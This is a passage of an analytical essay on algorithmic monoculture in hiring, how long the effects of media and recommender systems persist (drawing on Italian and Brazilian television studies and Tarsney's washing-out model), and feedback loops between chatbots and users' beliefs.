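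Sharing a large general-purpose model had less consistent effects. When the researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those built on a shared model had fewer failures in common than those trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the shared model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the photographs. Two institutions that build on the same model will not necessarily turn away the same people.

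Among real applicants in the pymetrics data, 10% of those who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both shares were higher than independent decisions would produce. As a rough guide, if each application had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, independent decisions would leave 3% of people with no recommendation after four applications and about one in 6,000 after ten. The true figures for independent decisions differ somewhat, because people who apply often may choose more selective positions.

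Shared data probably explain much of the excess. The company kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly once had the same results used in every application during that time. Some employers also used the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers.

Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts. They take this to suggest that the clustering is distinctive to centralised screening. I find the comparison weaker than it looks, because the researchers made the applications equally appealing apart from traits such as race and age, so employers had few other reasons to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful employers would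 often reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't tell how much of the clustering consists of mistakes.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models to simulate everyone applying everywhere. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. When they limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The monoculture in these data made the job search considerably longer for some people but did not shut anyone out of every job.

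### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan object that even a complete monoculture would not leave more people unemployed. If 90 firms each have one vacancy and 100 people apply, ten will end up without a job however the firms rank them. When all the firms use one list, the first hires the person at the top, the second hires the next person, and so on. Nadia's example measures wrongful rejections, which don't translate directly into unemployment because an employer that turns her down hires somebody else.

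I think this answers the claim that monoculture excludes more people, but not the worry that it keeps excluding the same ones. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate rankings can do this just as persistently. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again. With one shared list, a reversal would have changed who missed out. Either system could keep excluding the same people, so the answer depends on how real scores change from year to year. For example, a score based on game results that count for 330 days changes slowly.

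### How a better algorithm can produce worse decisions

Monoculture could also harm the institutions that adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms with one vacancy each. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can rank candidates with its own interviewers or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used interviewers.

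The following example uses the Mallows model, one of the paper's models of error. In it, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for interviewers and 0.46 for the algorithm. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The interviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

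| | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own interviewers | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whichever method the other firm uses. Both therefore choose it and get 1.236 each, although they would have got 1.241 each if both had used interviewers. If the shared algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second team of interviewers might notice her after the first overlooked her. She goes unhired 12.7% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% when they use separate interviewers.

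The proof assumes that both firms agree on what makes a candidate valuable and that their interviewers err independently. It also requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately. These conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every standard model. In the Plackett–Luce model, it makes no difference whether the firms share a ranking.

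"Worse off" here refers to the quality of the people firms hire. The theorem doesn't cover applicants' welfare. The losses are small in the paper's examples. In one, the loss is about 4%, and in another, each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) establish a limit on this loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) They prove that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, when each firm chooses for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. They call this worst-case limit reassuring, though losing half would still be serious. The guarantee requires rankings that are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate this condition badly enough,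 the loss has no limit. The result is therefore more reassuring about noisy rankings than about prejudiced ones.

Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) models firms competing for workers, who can each accept only one offer. Firms that evaluate candidates separately can hire much better people than firms that share an algorithm, even if each separate evaluation is much noisier. According to Hedden and Raghavan, this happens because a candidate needs a high score from only one firm, and with many firms, nearly every excellent candidate gets one. But if extreme errors are common enough, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes close to random.

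Applicants might still prefer the shared algorithm. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone the algorithm ranks high enough gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like best. Sending more applications tends to improve people's matches when firms evaluate separately, but not when they share a ranking. Separate evaluation therefore favours people with the time and money to apply widely.

A shared system could also combine many estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that firms did best when they shared one list based on the average of all their separate estimates. Separate lists did almost as well, and one ordinary shared estimate did worst. So decisions get worse when independent information is lost, which can happen with or without a common list. Collecting that many estimates is expensive, and a vendor has little reason to pay for ten when its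 customers will buy one.

### What a society tries, notices and rewards

A society often corrects a mistake because someone tried a different approach, others noticed that it worked, and the person who tried it benefited. Each of these steps could weaken when many institutions use the same kind of ranking. If every employer screens out people with unusual careers, nobody finds out how well they would have done. If every researcher finds papers through the same search engine, a sound paper ranked near the bottom may go unread, so nobody builds on it. If every funder rewards the work that ranks highly, people have less reason to attempt anything else.

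Hedden and Raghavan consider a version of this argument perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. In the monoculture, everyone saw all the earlier results. In the alternative, people belonged to separate groups and saw only their own group's results, apart from a few initial trials. People in the monoculture more often failed to find out which option was better.

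If the better option does badly in its first few trials by chance, everyone who sees the record avoids it, so it never gets a chance to recover. With several separate records, that option is unlikely to start badly in all of them. In the Music Lab experiment, too, researchers could see how much luck mattered only because they had run several separate worlds.

The drawback of separation is that each group must repeat mistakes that others have already made. A shared system could instead explore on purpose by sometimes promoting options with little evidence behind them. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study with data from a Fortune 500 company, in which an algorithm of this kind selected a more demographically diverse set of candidates than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates. But few customers want to buy something that is probably worse, such as a car, so that later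 buyers can learn from it.

This evidence comes from a simulation with two options and no rival firms. In a real market, a firm can profit by hiring good people whom other firms' software ranks too low, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that this limits how bad a monoculture can become. The argument works less well for public institutions, because a city council or a national health service usually has no competitor that would gain by finding good options its software ranked too low.

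### Seeing a shared mistake

Bodo and colleagues argue that personalised selection also weakens a society's ability to reflect on itself and change course. When everyone read the same front page, people knew roughly what their neighbours had seen. Now each person sees a different selection in private, and nobody can tell what people as a whole have been shown. This differs from the worry about monoculture, which is that institutions make the same choices, but both problems can occur together, as when a vendor applies one faulty rule to a million people who each see only their own result.

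Averages can hide such a fault even from the vendor. Under the usual US test for discrimination in hiring, a group's success rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

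However, the same study shows an advantage of shared software. The researchers could run 939 applicants through 495 models, which would be impossible with 495 interview panels. A vendor that finds a fault can also correct it for many employers at once, whereas changing the habits of thousands of hiring managers would take much longer. Outsiders can do this kind of check only if they can get the data, which pymetrics agreed to share in this case. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider a similar rule for hiring.

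### A new kind of risk or more exposure?

Some institutional uses give people more of what they already get from feeds. A city that recommends notices by clicks gives residents one more engagement ranking, and those who dislike it can look elsewhere. Ranking can also widen the choice. A recruiter with a search tool can find someone who never goes to careers fairs. Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies that found hiring algorithms helped employers identify non-traditional applicants, and others that found managers who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than managers who decided alone.

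I think institutional use adds a new kind of risk when the decision matters to the person, the person cannot bypass the ranking, and most of the alternatives depend on the same system or data. Someone who dislikes a feed can close it, but an applicant cannot opt out of an employer's screening without giving up on the job. Because the harm comes from the connection between decisions, it can be large even if each decision is slightly better than a human's.

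Dependence on one supplier also exposes many institutions to the same shock. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long HireVue outage could slow hiring at thousands of employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who made a similar point about lending after the financial crisis, when converging methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly" as economic conditions changed. A shock like that draws attention to the problem, but the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model can occur without a shock, and they warn that it could continue at a low level without anyone noticing.

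A lasting failure to discover better people, ideas or methods matters more to a society in the long run than a delayed job search or a slightly worse hire, but there is much less evidence for it. The pymetrics study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and most of the applicants in it applied only once. No comparable study has tracked what a scientific field, a school system or a government stopped trying because its members relied on the same ranking.

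## Whether the effects would last long enough to matter

A screening rule that keeps unusual candidates out of work for two years does a society little harm, but if it stayed in force for two centuries, it could change which talents that society develops. Duration matters in the same way for an angrier style of politics or a weaker habit of checking claims. Most of the evidence on recommenders covers only a few weeks or months, so we can infer little from it about how long their effects last.

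The philosopher William MacAskill asks three questions about any long-run change: how much it matters while it lasts (significance), how long it lasts (persistence), and whether it would have happened anyway (contingency). MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define the three so that they multiply:

change in value = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T)

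Here T is how long a feature of the world lasts after an event, ΔT is the part of that time that depends on the event, and ΔV is the value gained or lost as a result. The first factor is significance, the second is persistence and the third is contingency.

Suppose ranked feeds made hostile politics normal in some country in 2015, and it stays normal until 2065. Suppose also that if there had been no feeds, talk radio and cable television would have made it normal by 2030. Persistence is 50 years, but only 15 of those years are due to the feeds, so contingency is 0.3. If each year of hostile politics does 10 units of harm, the feeds are responsible for 10 × 50 × 0.3 = 150 of the 500 units. The 0.3 is the least certain number, because it depends on what would have happened without feeds, which nobody can observe.

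A change that scores very low on one question can be unimportant no matter how high it scores on the others. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, has lasted well over a century, but hardly anyone's life would have gone differently with another layout.

### Washing out

Many people expect the effects of almost anything done today to fade, as wars, inventions, elections and fashions leave the world much as it would have been anyway. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this process. An action puts the world into some state, and the difference lasts until an outside event either ends that state or would have brought it about even without the action. For example, a law that protects free speech stops making a difference once a dictator repeals it, or once parliament would have passed it anyway.

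If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate, the chance that the difference survives for a given time is

chance of survival = e^(−rate × years)

and its expected life is one divided by the rate.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Expected life | Chance of lasting 25 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 8% | 1 in 22,000 | Practically none |
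| 1% | 100 years | 78% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A shift in attitudes that loses only 1% of its size every month fades at about 12% a year, which is faster than the rate in the top row.

Tarsney's example shows how much depends on the rate of cancelling events. A philanthropist can spend a million dollars on public health now, for a gain of about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on research to prevent pandemics. Tarsney assumes, very cautiously, that the research raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion, and he counts only the benefits after those thousand years. The research does more good in expectation if the rate of cancelling events is below about 0.0135% a year, assuming people eventually settle other star systems, or below about one in 80 million a year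 if they never leave the solar system. With more generous assumptions about the research and about how many people the solar system could support, this second limit rises to 0.6% a year, at which the effect would be expected to last roughly 170 years.

Tarsney chose human survival because it is easy to quantify, but he intends the model to cover political institutions and moral values too. It is harder to believe that events would cancel effects on these at a low rate. Extinction cancels nearly everything else and is very hard to reverse, whereas people often change their institutions. If events cancelled a feed's influence on political culture at a rate of 1% a year, that influence would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting into the period that concerns Tarsney.

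Nobody knows the true rate at which events cancel a change, though, and this uncertainty raises the change's expected life. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 10% a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The expected life is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 years, although the change will most likely be gone in a decade or two. Almost all of its chance of lasting a century comes from the less likely case. Someone who worries about long-run effects can therefore accept that the effects of recommenders usually fade, and argue only that a few might not.

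Tarsney finds that uncertainty strengthens the case for long-run projects in the same way, but that the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical stakes. He calls a willingness to act on those "fanaticism". A 10% chance of a thousand-year effect is not tiny, unlike a one-in-a-billion chance of an effect that lasts until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

An effect also washes out only if something cancels it, and later changes may not do that, even if there are many of them. Imagine that a country's standard of public debate goes up or down one step each decade on the toss of a coin. If a feed moves the country from step 3 to step 2 today, nobody will be able to tell a century later, because the coin tosses will have moved it much further. But on average it will still be one step lower than it would have been. Tarsney mentions such random drift as a case his model doesn't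 cover. If instead voters tire of hostility and reward politicians who calm down, the country regains the lost step and the effect washes out. Political culture probably involves both random drift and this kind of correction, in unknown proportions.

A change in values also has to outlast the people who hold it. If each generation passes on 60% of a shift to the next, 13% is left after four generations, or about 120 years. If each passes on 90%, 66% is left. So the most useful historical evidence comes from media that reached people as children.

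### Cartoons, quiz shows and Berlusconi

Italy provides a rare test, because a commercial broadcaster reached some towns several years before others. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied the spread of Mediaset, the network that Silvio Berlusconi built in the early 1980s. It showed soap operas, action series, cartoons and quiz shows, but no news until 1991. Its signal reached about half the population in 1985 and, after a change in the law, 98% by the end of 1990. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994.

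The towns with early reception might have differed from the others in ways that also affected voting, so Durante and colleagues obtained the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters Mediaset used in 1985 and calculated the signal in each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities. They then calculated what the signal would have been without hills. Two neighbouring towns at the same distance from a transmitter should have had equal reception on flat ground, so any difference caused by a ridge was an accident of geography. The researchers compared towns within the same electoral district and the same local labour market.

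In a 2017 draft, Durante and colleagues estimated that early access to Mediaset, Berlusconi's television network, raised his party's vote in 1994 by about 1 percentage point. The effect lasted through five elections, until 2008. It vanished in 2013, but the same towns gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by a former comedian. The researchers conclude that early exposure had made voters more receptive to populists in general, not only to Berlusconi.

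Surveys of individuals showed an effect close to 10 points both among people who first got the channels before the age of ten and among those who got them at 55 or older. People also watched the most television at these ages. As adults, the children scored lower on tests of literacy and numeracy, took less interest in politics, and joined fewer voluntary associations. The older viewers grew attached to the channels and went on to watch Mediaset's news, which favoured Berlusconi.

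Like a recommender system, Mediaset picked its programmes to attract viewers, and those choices still seem to have changed how people voted a decade later. According to Berlusconi and several of his associates, he had no thought of entering politics until 1992 or 1993. But the political result also depended on a corruption scandal that destroyed the parties in his way, and on a candidate who suited that audience and owned the channels. A different candidate might not have benefited.

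If the chance of cancellation were 10% a year, an effect present in 1985 would have had a 10% chance of surviving the 23 years to 2008. At 1% a year the chance would have been 79%, and at 0.01% more than 99%. So the Italian result is evidence against the view that media effects always vanish within a few years, but it barely helps distinguish an effect that lasts a century from one that lasts ten thousand years. It may also overstate how long such effects usually last, since researchers are less likely to write about influences that left no trace. And because Mediaset stayed on the air throughout, we can't tell from the study whether its older viewers would have kept their loyalties if the channels had closed.

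Votes may also be the wrong measure of how long the effects last. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, argue that early access to the same channels had a lasting effect on values and worldviews, even more than on politics. A lasting change in values could lead voters to support one party after another, which would fit the switch from Berlusconi to a comedian.

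### Soap operas in Brazil and a warning about maps

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used a similar design in Brazil, where the Globo network's signal reached different areas in different years. Globo's soap operas mostly showed small families. Women in areas with the signal had fewer children than women in areas without it, and the difference was greatest among poorer women. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their children after soap opera characters, which suggests that the soap operas themselves had an effect, not just television in general.

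The study of Globo's soap operas is evidence that entertainment can change how many children people have, which is one of the most important decisions they make. It is weaker evidence that the effect persists, because it compares places with and without the programmes and doesn't test whether families grow again when the programmes stop. Birth rates also fell in many countries that never saw a Globo soap opera, so the network may have brought forward a change that was already coming. Even then, women can't reverse the decision once they are too old to have children, so the next generation will be a different size even if small families go out of fashion.

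The economist Morgan Kelly has criticised the statistics behind much research on historical persistence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he points out that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a map of thousands of places contains much less information than it seems to. He took published studies, replaced the historical cause with random noise that varied smoothly across the map, and found that the noise often "explained" the present as well as the historical cause had.

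Suppose that Italy's 8,100 municipalities came in clusters of 27 that always voted alike and always had the same reception. There would be only 300 independent observations, and the true margin of error would be about five times that of a calculation that treated every municipality as independent, so a result that looked overwhelming could easily be due to chance.

Kelly's criticism is weaker against these two studies than against work that links, say, a medieval trade route to modern incomes. Durante and colleagues compare towns within small areas and use only the part of the signal that hills explain, so broad contrasts, such as the one between northern and southern Italy, cannot produce their result. There is also no reason for a geographic coincidence to show up mainly among people who were under ten or over 55. In Brazil, the researchers followed the same areas over time, which removes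 the effect of permanent differences between them. Some of the problem remains, because one ridge can block the signal to a whole valley whose towns also share a newspaper, a priest or a factory, and regions that got Globo early may have been changing faster for other reasons.

### A loop that locks beliefs in

Television supports the idea that diffuse influences can last for decades. A stronger claim is that a feedback loop could hold a belief in place indefinitely, because each round makes people surer of it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) develops this claim for chatbots, whose models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again.

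In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes their own measurements and also consults an AI adviser, which has no measurements and only combines everyone's beliefs. The model's key assumption is that people mistakenly treat the adviser as an independent source. When its answer matches theirs, they become more confident, although its answer partly reflects their own opinion.

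Suppose there are 100 people, that the adviser gives each person's confidence 12% of its face value, and that each person does the same with the adviser's. One unit of confidence in one person's mind becomes 0.12 units in the adviser's. The adviser passes 12% of that to each of 100 people, so after one round trip there are 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44 units in the group, though nobody has learned anything. After another round trip there are 2.07. If trust is 8% instead, one unit shrinks to 0.64 and then 0.41. The tipping point is where

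number of people × adviser's trust in people × people's trust in adviser = 1

Below this threshold, the group's estimate is certain to approach the truth as measurements accumulate. Above it, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the chance that the estimate approaches the truth is zero.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't specify the size of the error. If the right answer is 10, a group that settles on 10.1 has locked in a false belief, as has one that settles on 50. Trust of 10% in each direction is enough to meet the theorem's condition with 100 people, but the condition doesn't become trivially easy to meet with a hundred million because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people give each member of a large crowd less weight, and five friends may influence someone more than a poll of five million strangers. People who realised that the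 adviser was partly echoing them could also discount its advice.

The researchers next used simulated conversations instead of equations. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both the adviser and 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether a falling population is good for the young. On every topic, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the run on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a group that started in two camps had almost all joined one of them after 200 rounds. But the simulated people received no new evidence, so nothing could have changed their minds back. Chatbots told to trust an authority may also change their opinions more easily than people do.

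To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and focused on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, those concepts should become less varied, and should do so faster whenever a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

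The results were mixed. Users of GPT-4 raised a narrower range of value-laden concepts over time, but users of GPT-3.5 raised a wider one. On the main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data to test. Other measures showed the same for two of the changes and were mostly inconclusive for the third. Among the heaviest users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

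Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Other changes around the same dates could have caused them. Chatbot messages are also a poor record of what people believe, since someone may stop asking about religion because they have started using the service for work. Nor does a narrower range of topics show that a society has become unable to give up a belief.

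The results apply only partly to feeds. A chatbot trained on everyone's reactions gives everybody similar answers, so its loop could draw a whole population towards one view. A personalised feed creates many separate loops, which might preserve the differences between groups while hardening opinion within each. A click predictor also doesn't combine its users' beliefs and show them the result. The closest equivalent is probably the count of likes or shares under a post. A reader may take 50,000 shares as 50,000 independent judgements, when many of the sharers saw the post only because earlier shares had raised its ranking. This is the same double counting as in the model, but it is unknown whether it is strong enough to pass the tipping point, and readers of a feed also regularly see news from outside the loop.

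### How quickly people undo the effects

Lock-in requires people to leave the feedback loop unchanged, and they haven't done that with recommenders. Facebook and X have both changed their ranking weights repeatedly, so the cause of any harmful effect that depended on one particular set of weights would seldom last long.

The effects of a ranking formula can last after people stop using it. X users who switched off the ranked feed kept following accounts they had followed while it was on. The practice of ranking by engagement has also lasted longer than any particular formula. MySpace gave way to Facebook and Twitter became X, but any new platform that depends on advertising has the same reasons to reward whatever keeps people active. The yearly rate of cancellation could therefore be above 50% for a quirk in a formula but only a few per cent for the business model behind it.

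There are alternatives to ranking feeds by engagement. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, an essay by an advocate of reform, describes Tournesol, a non-profit project that recommends YouTube videos according to what volunteers say more people ought to see. On Bluesky, users can choose among feeds that other users have built. But one commenter on the essay found that most of Bluesky's custom feeds were simple keyword searches, and another observed that Tournesol was struggling to attract a larger audience despite fairly mature software. An alternative does little to reverse an effect on a whole society if few people use it.

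Governments can require changes that no company would make alone. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. The direct effect of this rule is probably modest, since switching to X's chronological feed didn't detectably change people's views in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Enforcement has also been a weak point. A commenter on the same essay described the team that monitors platforms under the act as understaffed in its early days. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act for its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data, not for how it ranks posts.

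Limits for minors could have more influence on how long the effects last, if the Italian pattern holds and media affect children most strongly. New York's legislators voted in 2024 to require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an algorithmic feed. In December 2025 Australia began requiring certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. These rules might keep an effect from passing to the next generation even if they do nothing for adults, but they are too recent for anyone to know whether teenagers who grow up under them will turn out differently.

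The essay's most hopeful example is Taiwan. After student protests in 2014, the government brought citizens into policy debates through online tools such as Pol.is, which maps opinions and highlights statements that people on different sides agree with. The essay credits this with a dramatic improvement in Taiwanese democracy and calls it strong evidence that such reforms work. But one country without a comparison isn't strong evidence, and Taiwan had other reasons to support its institutions, including pressure from China. Still, its people went on using ordinary social media, so the case does count against the idea that a society with ranked feeds can only get worse at public debate.

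These corrections also apply only to feeds. Laws against engagement ranking would not stop a screening system from rejecting the same applicants everywhere, or undo the habit of judging claims by their popularity once it has spread beyond the platforms.

### If more capable AI arrives first

Yearly rates estimated from the past would be of little use if AI soon radically changed economies and governments. In Tarsney's terms, AI's arrival could be the event that cancels the effects of today's feeds. What X's formula rewarded in 2026 may have very little effect on a society in which AI systems do most of the work, write most of the news and advise most officials.

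Forecasters disagree widely about when this might happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued, task length would grow six- to eightfold each year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is at the slow end. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

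If AGI arrives soon, small effects will have less time to build up, but the effects feeds have already had are more likely to still be present.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Chance that a present effect survives 6 years, to 2032 | Chance that it survives 24 years, to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 55% | 9% |
| 1% | 94% | 79% |

The second column matters if recommenders are a risk factor. Vendrov and Nixon open their post with a related remark from the Center for Humane Technology that technology exceeds human vulnerabilities well before it surpasses human capability. On this view, feeds could weaken people's judgement just before they need it most.

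*Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* sketches how that could end badly, with poor recommendations leading to poor public understanding, then to misinformed politicians, and finally to catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. It adds that feeds which inflame hostility between countries could make an AI race more likely. It also warns of "mute news", important subjects that get no attention because something more exciting crowds them out. Its example is a report by the UN's climate panel that came out just as the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris Saint-Germain.

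Newspapers and television also covered Messi enthusiastically, so the example is better evidence of what people like to read than of what ranking does. The steps in the argument are unevenly supported. Experiments show that ranking changes what people see and sometimes shifts their opinions slightly. There is much less evidence that ranking makes politicians worse informed, and none here that a politician with a better feed would make better decisions about AI.

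An effect that would normally fade could also become permanent. Tarsney points out that some features of institutions or values might be easy to change for a while and then become very hard to change. This could happen during the transition to advanced AI if the people in control used AI to lock in the values of the time, including whatever feeds had done to those values by then. Suppose the transition has a 10% chance of working this way, and that before then events cancel a feed's effect at a rate of 10% a year. The effect has about a 5.5% chance of becoming permanent if the transition comes in six years, and about 0.9% if it comes in 24. Without a transition of this kind, its chance of lasting even a century is one in 22,000.

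The 10% figure is invented, and the people who control the AI might hold values that feeds did not shape. The effect would last only if ranking changed what those people want or what voters can make them do. The experiments on feeds recruited ordinary users, not heads of government or executives of AI companies.
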